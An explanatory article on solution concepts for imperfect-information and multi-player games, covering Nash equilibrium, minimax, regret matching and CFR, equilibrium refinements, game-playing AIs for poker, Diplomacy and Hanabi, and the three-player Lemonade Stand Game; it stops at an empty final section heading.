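# Solution concepts for multi-player imperfect-information games and cooperation with humans

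## Games, strategies and what a solution concept is for

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A *solution concept* is a rule for deciding which ways of playing a game count as solutions. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash defined it in 1950 for games with any number of players and any pattern of payoffs.

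In games of *imperfect information*, players act without knowing everything about the state of play, because rivals hold hidden cards or write their orders simultaneously. If such a game has two players and one's gain is exactly the other's loss, the minimax theorem implies that an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. This guarantee no longer holds when there is a third player or a partner to cooperate with, and researchers disagree about what should replace it, especially when the other players are people.

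### A hand of poker as a tree

Ann and Bob each put one chip in a pot. The deck holds two cards, an ace and a queen. Ann draws one and looks at it. Bob draws nothing, but it helps to imagine a king lying face up in front of him. Ann either folds and loses her chip, or bets one more. If she bets, Bob either folds and loses his chip, or calls by matching the bet. If he calls, Ann turns over her card and wins the pot if it is the ace or loses it if it is the queen.

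This hand is an *extensive-form game*, which is a tree whose branches are moves. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. The game has a list of players plus *chance*, which here deals each card with probability ½. A *history* is the sequence of moves so far and corresponds to a point in the tree. The definition specifies who moves and which actions are legal at every history that does not end the game, and each player's payoff at every history that does.

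Games represent hidden information with *information sets*, groups of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. Ann has two, one for each card, since she has seen hers. Bob has only one, because when he faces a bet he cannot tell whether the history is "ace, bet" or "queen, bet". He has to choose the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, for both. Simultaneous moves can be represented in the same way, by having one player move first and putting all the possible results into a single information set for the next. A board game without cards or dice can therefore have imperfect information if its players move simultaneously.

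Game theorists usually assume *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they did or saw. Formally, if two histories are in the same information set of Ann's, she must have passed through the same earlier information sets and taken the same actions in both.

A *strategy*, or policy, gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. (Under perfect recall, players lose nothing by randomising at one information set at a time instead of drawing a complete plan before the hand.) Suppose Ann always bets the ace and bluffs with the queen one time in three, while Bob calls two bets in three. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the chance of every ending:

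| Ending | Probability | Ann's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, bet, call | 1/3 | +2 |
| Ace, bet, fold | 1/6 | +1 |
| Queen, fold | 1/3 | −1 |
| Queen, bet, call | 1/9 | −2 |
| Queen, bet, fold | 1/18 | +1 |

A sixth ending, in which Ann folds the ace, has probability zero. Ann's *expected payoff* is the sum of her payoffs, each weighted by its probability, and it comes to one third of a chip per hand. In symbols, player $i$'s expected payoff is $u_i(\sigma)=\sum_z \pi^\sigma(z)\,u_i(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the full set of strategies, $z$ runs over the endings and $\pi^\sigma(z)$ is the probability of reaching $z$.

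### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A *best response* is a strategy that earns as much as possible given the other players' strategies. When Ann holds the queen, folding loses 1, while bluffing wins 1 if Bob folds and loses 2 if he calls. If he calls two times in three, bluffing also loses 1 on average, so any mixture of the two is a best response. Bob is similarly indifferent when Ann bets, because given how she plays, she then holds the ace three times in four, and calling loses him 1 on average, the same as folding.

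Each strategy is thus a best response to the other, and the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. The general condition is that for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i'$,

$$u_i(\sigma^*) \;\ge\; u_i(\sigma_i',\,\sigma_{-i}^*),$$

where $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for the equilibrium strategies of everybody except $i$. If players can gain by deviating, but never more than some small amount $\varepsilon$, the strategies form an approximate or *ε-Nash equilibrium*.

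*Exploitability* measures how much a player could gain by knowing the other players' strategies and best-responding to them. If Ann bluffs with every queen and Bob knows it, he calls every time, and her average payoff falls from a third of a chip to zero. If she never bluffs, he folds to every bet, and her average is again zero. Either habit is exploitable by a third of a chip. Fu and colleagues add the two players' shortfalls into a single figure. With three or more players, we can still add up what each would gain by deviating alone, but a low total no longer protects anyone when several opponents change strategies at once.

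Every finite game has an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves this in less than a page. One set of strategies, with one for each player, "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first set is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. Nash showed that the mapping from each set of strategies to the sets that counter it meets the conditions of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Some set must therefore counter itself, which makes it an equilibrium. Nash (1951) gave a more direct proof. The theorem depends on allowing players to randomise. In the poker hand, if Ann always bluffs, Bob should always call, but then Ann should stop bluffing, Bob should fold, and Ann should bluff again.

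Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but doesn't fix the number. His paper closes with the remark that in the two-player zero-sum case all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, "but this need not occur in general". For example, suppose two partners in separate rooms each have a left and a right button, and both earn 1 if they press the same side and 0 otherwise. Both pressing left is an equilibrium worth 1 to each partner, and so is both pressing right. Both tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing while the other keeps tossing, but its expected payoff is only ½.

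### Four kinds of game

The poker hand is a *two-player zero-sum game*. The button game is its opposite, a *common-payoff game*, in which everyone receives the same amount and the whole difficulty lies in coordinating. *General-sum games* are those in which the payoffs need not add up to a constant, so that all the players can gain or lose together. Finally there are *multi-player zero-sum games*, where three or more payoffs always add up to the same total. (Whether that total is zero makes no strategic difference.)

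This last class is easy to misjudge, because "zero-sum" suggests that there is nothing to cooperate about. With two players that is right. With seven whose payoffs always sum to 1, the joint payoff of any two is

$$u_1+u_2 \;=\; 1-(u_3+u_4+u_5+u_6+u_7),$$

and the pair can raise it by pushing down the other five. They have a common interest for as long as somebody else pays. The terminology in the literature wobbles accordingly. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the board game Diplomacy as zero-sum in one appendix and list it among general-sum games in another. Strictly the first label is correct, but the second is the better guide to how any two of the seven players stand to each other.

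### Three jobs for a solution concept

People ask different things of a solution concept, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

One use of a solution concept is to advise players. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) imagine an adviser who recommends a strategy to every player. If the recommended strategies are not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring the advice while the others follow it. An equilibrium passes what they call an announcement test, in which all the players announce their strategies at once and nobody wants to reconsider. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the adviser speaks to every player. It gives much less support to advice for a single player whose partners are strangers who never heard it, since advice to press left is useless if the partner is about to press right.

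Solution concepts are also used to predict behaviour, with an equilibrium treated as a resting point that people might reach as they adjust to one another. Holt and Roth report that behaviour converges to equilibrium quickly in some laboratory games, while in others equilibrium is a persistently poor predictor. The prisoner's dilemma began as a demonstration of this problem. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran it at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Each of the two players earned more by defecting whatever the other chose, so mutual defection was the only equilibrium, though both earned more if both cooperated. In that experiment and in many later ones, people often cooperated to some extent anyway. Defection is therefore a poor prediction of what people will do in this game, although it is hard to fault as advice to a player who cares only about the payoffs of a single round.

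A solution concept can also be useful for describing play but not for advising players. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, a later concept that Holt and Roth discuss, players choose more randomly when the difference in expected payoff between their options is small. This accounts for some laboratory data that Nash equilibrium misses, but it would be odd advice, since it amounts to telling players to make mistakes.

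Designers of game-playing programs can also use a solution concept in a way economists rarely needed, as an agent's *training target*, which is what its learning algorithm is meant to approach. The usual method is *self-play*, in which the program plays a great many games against copies of itself and shifts probability towards the actions that earned more. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in two-player zero-sum games, principled self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and the equilibrium's safety holds against humans too. In games that involve cooperation, they argue, self-play alone guarantees nothing about results with humans, even with infinite computing power and memory. Humans may coordinate in a few of the many workable ways, and the program may have settled on others.

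*Cross-play* tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Write $J(\pi,\pi')$ for the average score when strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ play together. If two runs produce $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the self-play scores are $J(\pi_1,\pi_1)$ and $J(\pi_2,\pi_2)$, and the cross-play score is $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. In the button game, one run may settle on left and another on right. Both runs have reached a Nash equilibrium and get a perfect score of 1 in self-play, but their cross-play score is 0.

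### Poker, Diplomacy and Hanabi

**Six-player poker.** In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. Players may bet any amount up to all the chips in front of them. At a six-player table, the winner's chips come from the other five players, so the game is zero-sum apart from the house's fee. Alliances rarely form because the rules forbid collusion and a hand lasts only minutes. Bakhtin and colleagues call the game "highly adversarial" and count it among the successes of self-play beyond two players. It differs only mildly from the two-player case, adding opponents but little cooperation.

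**Diplomacy.** Seven players command Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain *supply centres*. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Each power starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and once per game year it builds or disbands units to match its number of centres. There is no luck after the start. On each movement turn, all the players secretly write an order for every unit (hold, move, support another unit, or carry an army across water), then reveal their orders at the same time. With about 26 valid orders per unit and up to 17 units, one player can have some $10^{24}$ combinations of orders.

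In Diplomacy, all units are equally strong, so players use support orders to break deadlocks. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example. If France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy and a German unit tries to enter too, neither gets in. If the French army in Marseille supports the move, France has two units against one and takes the province. But if Italy also attacks Marseille from Piedmont, it cuts the support and restores the deadlock. Players may also support another power's units, but *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) notes that a support order often has no effect unless it is combined with specific other orders. German support for a French move into Burgundy has no effect if France orders anything else that turn, so allies have to arrive at the same plan before either sees the other's orders.

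Games often end in an agreed draw, in part because the other players tend to gang up on a leader. Researchers commonly score a draw by *sum of squares*, under which a player with $C_i$ centres receives $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$. The seven scores add up to 1, so an agent that is only as strong as its six equal opponents averages 1/7, or about 14.3%. The formula can also be used to measure the value of an alliance. If six powers hold five centres each and the seventh holds four, each of the six scores 15.1%. If two of them jointly conquer the seventh and take two centres each, their scores rise to 24.7% each, while the other four drop to 12.6% without losing any centres.

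Messages between players in Diplomacy are called "press". *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a Press version with private messages, a Public Press version with messages everyone sees, and a No Press version with no messages. Even in No Press, players signal through their orders. They propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or a draw by ordering convoys to landlocked Switzerland.

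Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five people. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for artificial agents. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names one colour or rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that does not fit. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Some experiments still count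 the cards already played, according to *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), so scores from different experiments are not always comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a partner points to a single card and calls it red while the red stack is still empty, the card is probably the red 1, because the partner would have little other reason to mention it. The inference is safe only if the partner follows the same convention when choosing hints.

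## Two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium play is safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, a single number describes every outcome, since whatever one player wins the other loses. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when she plays strategy $x$ and her opponent plays $y$. She wants the number high and he wants it low. If she had to reveal $x$ before he chose, she should expect the most damaging reply, so the most she could secure is $\max_x\min_y u(x,y)$. If he had to reveal first, he could hold her to $\min_y\max_x u(x,y)$. Replying second is never a disadvantage, so the first number cannot exceed the second. The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the two are equal as long as both players may randomise:

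$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)\;=\;\min_y\max_x u(x,y)\;=\;v.$$

The common number $v$ is the *value* of the game. Fu and colleagues state the theorem for imperfect-information games with perfect recall, so it covers poker as well as small tables of payoffs. In the hand between Ann and Bob, the value to Ann is one third of a chip.

If $x^*$ is an equilibrium strategy for the first player, then $u(x^*,y)\ge v$ for every $y$. She earns at least the game's value $v$ on average, whatever her opponent does or says. This holds even if he knows her strategy in advance, provided he cannot predict her random draws. She can still lose any particular hand, because the guarantee concerns expected payoffs.

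The players also don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play. Suppose $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria. Since $y$ is the second player's best response to $x$, switching to $y'$ cannot lower $u$. Since $x'$ is the first player's best response to $y'$, switching from $x$ to $x'$ cannot lower it either. Hence

$$u(x,y)\;\le\;u(x,y')\;\le\;u(x',y').$$

Swapping the roles of the two equilibria gives $u(x',y')\le u(x',y)\le u(x,y)$, so all four payoffs are equal. The first player can't get more than $u(x',y')$ against $y'$, and $x$ already gets her that much. The second player can't hold her below $u(x,y)$ when she plays $x$, and $y'$ already holds her to that. So $(x,y')$ is an equilibrium too. This property is called *interchangeability*. The button game lacks it, since pressing left fails with a partner who presses right.

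### A small game solved by hand

The table gives the row player's payoffs in a game where both players choose at the same time. The column player receives the negative of each number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the row player chooses row 1 with probability $p$, her expected payoff is $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ against column 1 and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ against column 2. Raising $p$ increases the first payoff and decreases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p=0.4$. This guarantees her an expected payoff of 0.2. Similarly, the column player can hold her to 0.2 by choosing column 1 with probability 0.4.

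If the column player always chooses column 1, the equilibrium strategy still earns 0.2 per round, while always playing row 1 would earn 2. The equilibrium player therefore forgoes 1.8 per round. But a player who commits to row 1 loses 1 per round as soon as her opponent switches to column 2.

Equilibrium strategies profit from some errors. If Ann folded her aces, she would lose a chip per hand on average instead of winning a third of one, and Bob would gain the difference without changing his strategy. Folding an ace does worse against Bob's equilibrium strategy, whereas always choosing column 1 does as well against the 0.4 mixture as any other choice. *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of course notes, describes a compromise in which a player starts from an equilibrium, adds up the "gifts" the opponent has made through errors, and risks no more than that total on trying to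 exploit him. In the small game, a player who mixes at 0.4 would have nothing to risk, because no choice of column is a gift.

### How self-play finds an equilibrium

Simple self-play, in which each player best-responds to the other's last move, never settles in this game. Row 1 invites column 2, which invites row 2, which invites column 1, which brings back row 1. *Regret matching* replaces these jumps with a gentler rule. After each round, a player works out for every action how much more it would have earned than the strategy she actually used, and adds this to a running total, the action's regret $R(a)$. In the next round she plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

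$$x(a)=\frac{\max\{0,R(a)\}}{\sum_b\max\{0,R(b)\}}.$$

If no regret is positive, she plays all actions equally often.

Suppose both players start at fifty-fifty and use expected payoffs instead of sampling moves. In round 1 the row player's mixture earns 0.25, while row 1 alone would have earned 0.5 and row 2 nothing. Her regrets are +0.25 and −0.25, so she plays only row 1 in round 2. By the same arithmetic, the column player moves to column 2 and beats her. Row 2 would have earned her 2 more, which brings her regrets to 0.25 and 1.75. In round 3 she therefore plays row 1 with probability 0.25/2 = 0.125.

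| Round | Probability of row 1 | Probability of column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The players are still going around the same cycle, but the averages over all rounds converge slowly to 0.4. After eight rounds, the averages are 0.27 and 0.48.

To see why the averages converge, let $\bar u$ be the row player's average payoff per round, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the two players' average strategies. Suppose that each player's average regret has fallen to $\varepsilon$ or less. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the row player more than $\bar u+\varepsilon$ against the opponent's actual sequence of play. Expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so facing that sequence is worth the same on average as facing $\bar y$. The column player's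 regret gives the matching statement from his side:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)\le \bar u+\varepsilon,\qquad \min_y u(\bar x,y)\ge \bar u-\varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $\bar u$:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\;\le\;2\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the total the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's average strategy. As regret vanishes, this gain does too, and the average strategies approach an equilibrium. The cancellation works only because one player's payoff is the negative of the other's. In other games, vanishing regret leads to a looser solution concept, coarse correlated equilibrium. The version of regret matching in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, which samples moves, needs at worst on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, so halving the error can take four times as many rounds.

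### From tables to game trees

A plan for a whole game of poker specifies an action at every information set, and there are far too many plans to keep a regret for each. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) runs a separate regret matcher at every information set. Each matcher scores an action by its *counterfactual value*, which is the expected payoff after taking it. This expectation weights each history in the information set by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to it. The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so she keeps learning about situations that her current strategy avoids.

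In Ann and Bob's hand, for example, suppose both start by choosing each action half the time. A bet with an ace and a bet with a queen each have weight ½ × ½ = ¼ for Bob. Calling is worth ¼ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = 0 to him, and folding is worth −½. His even mixture is worth −¼, so his regret is +¼ for calling and −¼ for folding, and in the second round he always calls. Ann has positive regret for betting with either card (0.625 with the ace, 0.125 with the queen), so in the second round she always bets. Because Bob now calls every bet, her bluffs lose. Her regret for folding the queen rises to 0.375, and in the third round she bluffs with one queen in four.

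Each player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at their information sets, so reducing every local regret reduces the total, and the argument about averages applies again. The average at an information set gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach it. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) describes two extensions for large games. Monte Carlo CFR samples paths through the tree instead of traversing all of it, and Deep CFR replaces the tables of regrets and strategies with neural networks that generalise across similar situations.

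### Poker, and solvers in 2025 and 2026

According to *SpinGPT* (2025), CFR appeared in 2007, and in 2015 the program Cepheus used a variant to compute a near-perfect equilibrium strategy for two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. No-limit hold'em is far larger, but Libratus and DeepStack defeated professionals at the two-player version in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Libratus won with "overbets", bets unusually large for the size of the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time. Programs trained by self-play don't learn from human habits, and in two-player zero-sum games they don't need to.

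Both programs used *subgame solving*, which means that during play they worked out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game they had reached. Libratus used the common form of the method, which starts from a *blueprint*, a coarse strategy for the whole game computed beforehand. DeepStack instead relied on learned estimates of the value of later positions. A later program, ReBeL, unified the two approaches, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

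Fu and colleagues (2025) report that the leading poker solvers still rely on CFR and its variants, which need far more memory for full no-limit hold'em than is available. Solvers therefore group similar hands together and lose some accuracy. *GPU-CFR* (2026) claims an 80-fold speed-up from running the algorithm on graphics processors.

Researchers have also had success with neural networks trained through self-play. Such methods long had little success in *Stratego*, a board wargame in which players hide the identity of their pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which combined self-play with search during the game and beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for Generals.io, a real-time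 strategy game, in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Straka and colleagues found that a moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. This resembles the averaging in CFR, but averaging a network's parameters is not the same as averaging its strategies, and the proof above does not apply.

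### Beating people and being unexploitable

These match results measure strength against particular opponents, whereas the minimax guarantee covers every possible opponent. The agent DORA shows how much the two can differ.

A team at Facebook AI Research trained DORA, without any human games, on a two-player variant of Diplomacy that keeps the usual map and orders but has only France and Austria. At each turn, one network proposes a limited set of candidate orders for both sides, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. Regret matching then finds an approximate equilibrium of the game restricted to these candidates, and both networks train towards the result. Because the candidates are a tiny fraction of the legal combinations, DORA also looks for better replies by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* shows a position in which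 France is comfortable unless Austria plays one of two particular combinations of orders, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries.

DORA played 26 games against top players of the variant, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which experienced players consider much harder to play. Its overall average was 87%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. An adjustment to reduce random variation lowered this to 78%, still well above an even score.

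The team then froze DORA and trained a second agent solely to beat it, starting from copies of DORA's networks. This exploiter won 90.5% of its games. When DORA also searched for extra candidate orders during play, the exploiter still won 85.8%. A simpler exploiter, which treated DORA as a black box, won 77%.

An exact equilibrium strategy that played both sides equally often would average at least 50% against anyone. DORA scored under 10% against its exploiter, so it was far from equilibrium, even though it was beating the best humans available. The team proved that an idealised version of the algorithm, with exact tables in place of networks, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that result gives little indication of how good the approximation is. They also note that exploiting a fixed opponent is easier than being hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't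 need to balance its own probabilities. The exploiter's 90.5% score is only a lower bound on DORA's weakness, since a better exploiter might win more.

The theorem is still useful in practice. An approximate equilibrium strategy with exploitability $\varepsilon$ earns, on average, at most $\varepsilon$ less than the game's value, and in a game the size of limit hold'em a solver can make that loss tiny. In larger games nobody can compute the exact best response, so researchers can only search for weaknesses. With only one opponent, DORA did not need to match other players' conventions, which it failed to do in the seven-player game.

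### Bad play after an opponent's mistake

Even an exact equilibrium strategy can play foolishly in situations that should never arise. *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, by Miltersen and Sørensen, gives the example of a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a full deck. Player 1 may end the game with no money changing hands, or offer Player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 should end the game. If she does, Player 2 never has to guess, so every guess is part of some equilibrium. When Miltersen and Sørensen ran standard game-solving software on Guess-the-Ace, it returned a strategy of always guessing that the card *is* the ace of spades.

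This strategy is safe, since Player 2 can't lose money. But if Player 1 blunders and makes the offer, Player 2 earns about $19 on average, while the opposite guess would earn about $981. Game theorists have proposed many *refinements* of Nash equilibrium, which are extra conditions that rule out equilibria like this one.

*Subgame perfect equilibrium* requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that players could treat as a game of its own. It works well when players see everything, but it rules out no equilibria in Guess-the-Ace. Player 2's single information set contains both "ace on top" and "another card on top". Any smaller piece of the tree would split that set, so the only subgame is the whole game.

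A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* specifies both strategies and beliefs, which are the probabilities a player assigns to the histories in each information set. Each strategy must be a best response given those beliefs, even in information sets that play should never reach. In the information sets that play does reach, the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. Versions of the concept differ in how far they restrict beliefs elsewhere. The stricter *sequential equilibrium* requires beliefs to be the limit of those that arise when every action has some small probability. In Guess-the-Ace, this fixes the chance that the ace is on top at 1/52, so Player 2 has to guess that it isn't. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) adapts CFR to compute perfect Bayesian equilibria and proves this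 version correct for two-player zero-sum games.

Even with beliefs about past play specified, a sequential equilibrium strategy can fail to profit from an opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen describe a three-card poker game in which a player holds the ace, the best card, and the opponent bets. She can call or raise. Raising earns the same as calling against a sensible opponent, who would fold, and more against one who calls the raise by mistake. The software's strategy was to call, yet it was part of a sequential equilibrium.

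*Quasi-perfect equilibrium* deals with both problems. It assumes that opponents occasionally "tremble", or choose wrong actions by mistake, and then lets the probability of these mistakes shrink to zero. A player guards against her opponent's future errors but assumes that she will make none herself. In the older *extensive-form perfect equilibrium*, she also guards against her own errors, which can distort her play. In an example from *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026), a player can stop and receive 1, or continue and choose between 1 and 0. She must stop if she might err at the second choice, but both options are equally good if she assumes she won't. For programs that face people, *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm) presents a refinement in which only the human side trembles.

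Quasi-perfection also has a flaw. In "matching pennies on Christmas day", a game due to Miltersen and Sørensen, one player hides heads or tails and the other wins a dollar for guessing right. The hider can also give the guesser a dollar, which she never should. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* that in one quasi-perfect equilibrium, the guesser always calls heads after receiving a gift. If the hider gives the dollar and hides tails, he ends with only $1, whereas guessing heads or tails with equal probability would have earned him $1.50 on average. *Proper equilibrium* excludes this by assuming that mistakes that lose more are much rarer than mistakes that lose less. Against a guesser who always calls heads after a gift, giving the dollar and hiding tails loses less than giving it and hiding heads,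 so it is the more common mistake and he should call tails instead.

These conditions need not make solving a game much harder. Ganzfried lists nine refinements, including proper and quasi-perfect equilibrium, that algorithms can compute in polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games.

### Refinements inside search

Play can reach a part of the game that the solver neglected even when the opponent doesn't blunder. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, found the same problem in subgame solving, where it weakens play even against a rational opponent.

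When a program re-solves a subgame, it can't assume that the opponent got there by following the blueprint. It therefore solves a modified version, called a *gadget game*, which gives the opponent an imaginary choice at the start. In the common "resolving" version, the opponent can either enter the subgame or leave with the payoff they could have had against the blueprint. Any equilibrium of the gadget game yields a strategy at least as safe as the blueprint. But there can be infinitely many such equilibria, and their values can differ widely in the real game even though they are the same in the gadget game.

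Kubíček and colleagues illustrate this with another version of matching pennies. The guesser wins 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or can forfeit and lose 1, which is never sensible. Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads the other half. It earns 0 against heads and −½ against tails. In the resolving game, the opponent is content to leave with those payoffs, so the part where the guesser acts is never reached. Forfeiting half the time therefore still counts as an equilibrium, and the solver may return the bad blueprint unchanged. Another construction, "max-margin", maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint and returns heads with probability ¾ and tails with ¼. This guarantees the guesser ¼, whereas an even mixture would guarantee ½.

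Their remedy is a light refinement that forces the opponent to enter the subgame by every route with some tiny probability, and it needs no trembles anywhere else. Forfeiting then reduces expected payoff, so it disappears from the solution. The route probabilities matter too, and Kubíček and colleagues recommend taking them from the blueprint. They tested the method on small versions of Goofspiel (a bidding card game), Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, using 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR and 20 random ones for each game. The refined solutions were never more exploitable than the ordinary ones and in some cases cut exploitability by more than half. CFR needed more rounds to converge to them, although stopping early did no harm. The method has not yet been tried on Texas hold'em, the game for which subgame solving is best known.

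## What equilibrium play loses with three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever hurts one player helps the other by the same amount. With a third player, this is no longer true. Bob may have a move that takes a chip from Ann and gives it to Carol without changing his own payoff, so he has no selfish reason to avoid it. Nash's theorem still guarantees that an equilibrium exists. But different equilibria of the same game can give a player different payoffs, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined, and an equilibrium strategy no longer limits how much its user can lose.

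### Three lemonade stands on a ring

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate the problem. Ann, Bob and Carol simultaneously choose where to set up their stands on a circular beach, and each wants to be far from the others. Suppose there are twelve places, numbered 0 to 11 around the circle, and each player's payoff is the distance to the nearest rival.

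If the three stand at 0, 4 and 8, each earns 4. Ann, at 0, can't gain by moving, because she is already midway along the wider gap between her rivals, and the best place in the narrower gap is only 2 away from each of them. The same is true of Bob and Carol, so this is an equilibrium, and so are {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Now suppose each player works out an equilibrium alone. Ann takes 0 from the first, Bob takes 5 from the second, and Carol takes 10 from the third. Ann and Carol are only 2 apart and earn 2 each, while Bob earns 5. Ann could earn 3 by moving to 1 or 2, so the combination is not an equilibrium.

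In a two-player zero-sum game, interchangeability would have prevented this. Here there are 24 evenly spaced equilibria, counting each assignment of players to places separately. If each player independently picks one at random and takes their own place in it, they end up evenly spaced with probability 1/72, and their average payoff is just under 2.

The game has no single value either. If all three choose places uniformly at random, nobody can gain by changing, because every place is equally good against random rivals. That is also an equilibrium, and it is worth just under 2 to each player instead of 4. (Brown and Sandholm describe the players as evenly spaced in every equilibrium, which is true only if nobody randomises.)

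In this version the total payoff varies, so the game is not zero-sum. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes the original rules, which have a fixed total but the same problem. Each player earns the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next stand anticlockwise, and the three payoffs always total 24. If two players share a place, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three share, each gets 8. Stands at 0, 4 and 8 earn 8 each. Stands at 0, 3 and 6 earn 9, 6 and 9, which is also an equilibrium because no player can do better by moving alone.

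### Two against one

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players may still gain by changing together. Under the original rules, suppose Ann is at 0, Bob at 4 and Carol at 8. If Ann alone moves to 3, or Carol alone moves to 5, the one who moves still earns 8. If both move, Bob is between them and earns 2, while Ann and Carol earn 11 each. The original arrangement is an equilibrium even though Ann and Carol could each gain 3 at Bob's expense.

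Robert Aumann's *strong equilibrium*, from 1959, requires that no group of players can change their strategies together in a way that benefits every member. No fixed arrangement of the three stands meets this condition, because some pair could always do better by moving together. The stricter definition therefore identifies the weakness in Bob's position but does not give him a better one.

If Bob chooses his place uniformly at random, he earns at least 6 on average wherever the other two stand. They can hold him to exactly 6 by standing opposite each other. Zinkevich and colleagues call this his safe value. Each player can secure 6, but the three guarantees add up to only 18 of the 24 available. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' guarantees add up to the whole total. In this game, the remaining 6 goes to whichever players cooperate, and a player who cares only about safety may end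 up with less than an equal share.

Computer programs can find such partners without exchanging messages. In 2009 and 2010, nine teams entered programs in a tournament that repeated the game for 100 rounds per match. Zinkevich and colleagues report that two programs stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first year and 96.7% in the second, compared with 22.9% for random play. At least one program scored below the safe value in 14.8% of rounds in the first year and 1.6% in the second, compared with 41.7% for random play. So the programs mostly formed stable partnerships and rarely used sandwiches. In a trial before the first tournament, a program that never moved had beaten a range of sophisticated ones, probably because a partner can easily position itself opposite a stand that stays put.

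### Why equilibria become hard to compute

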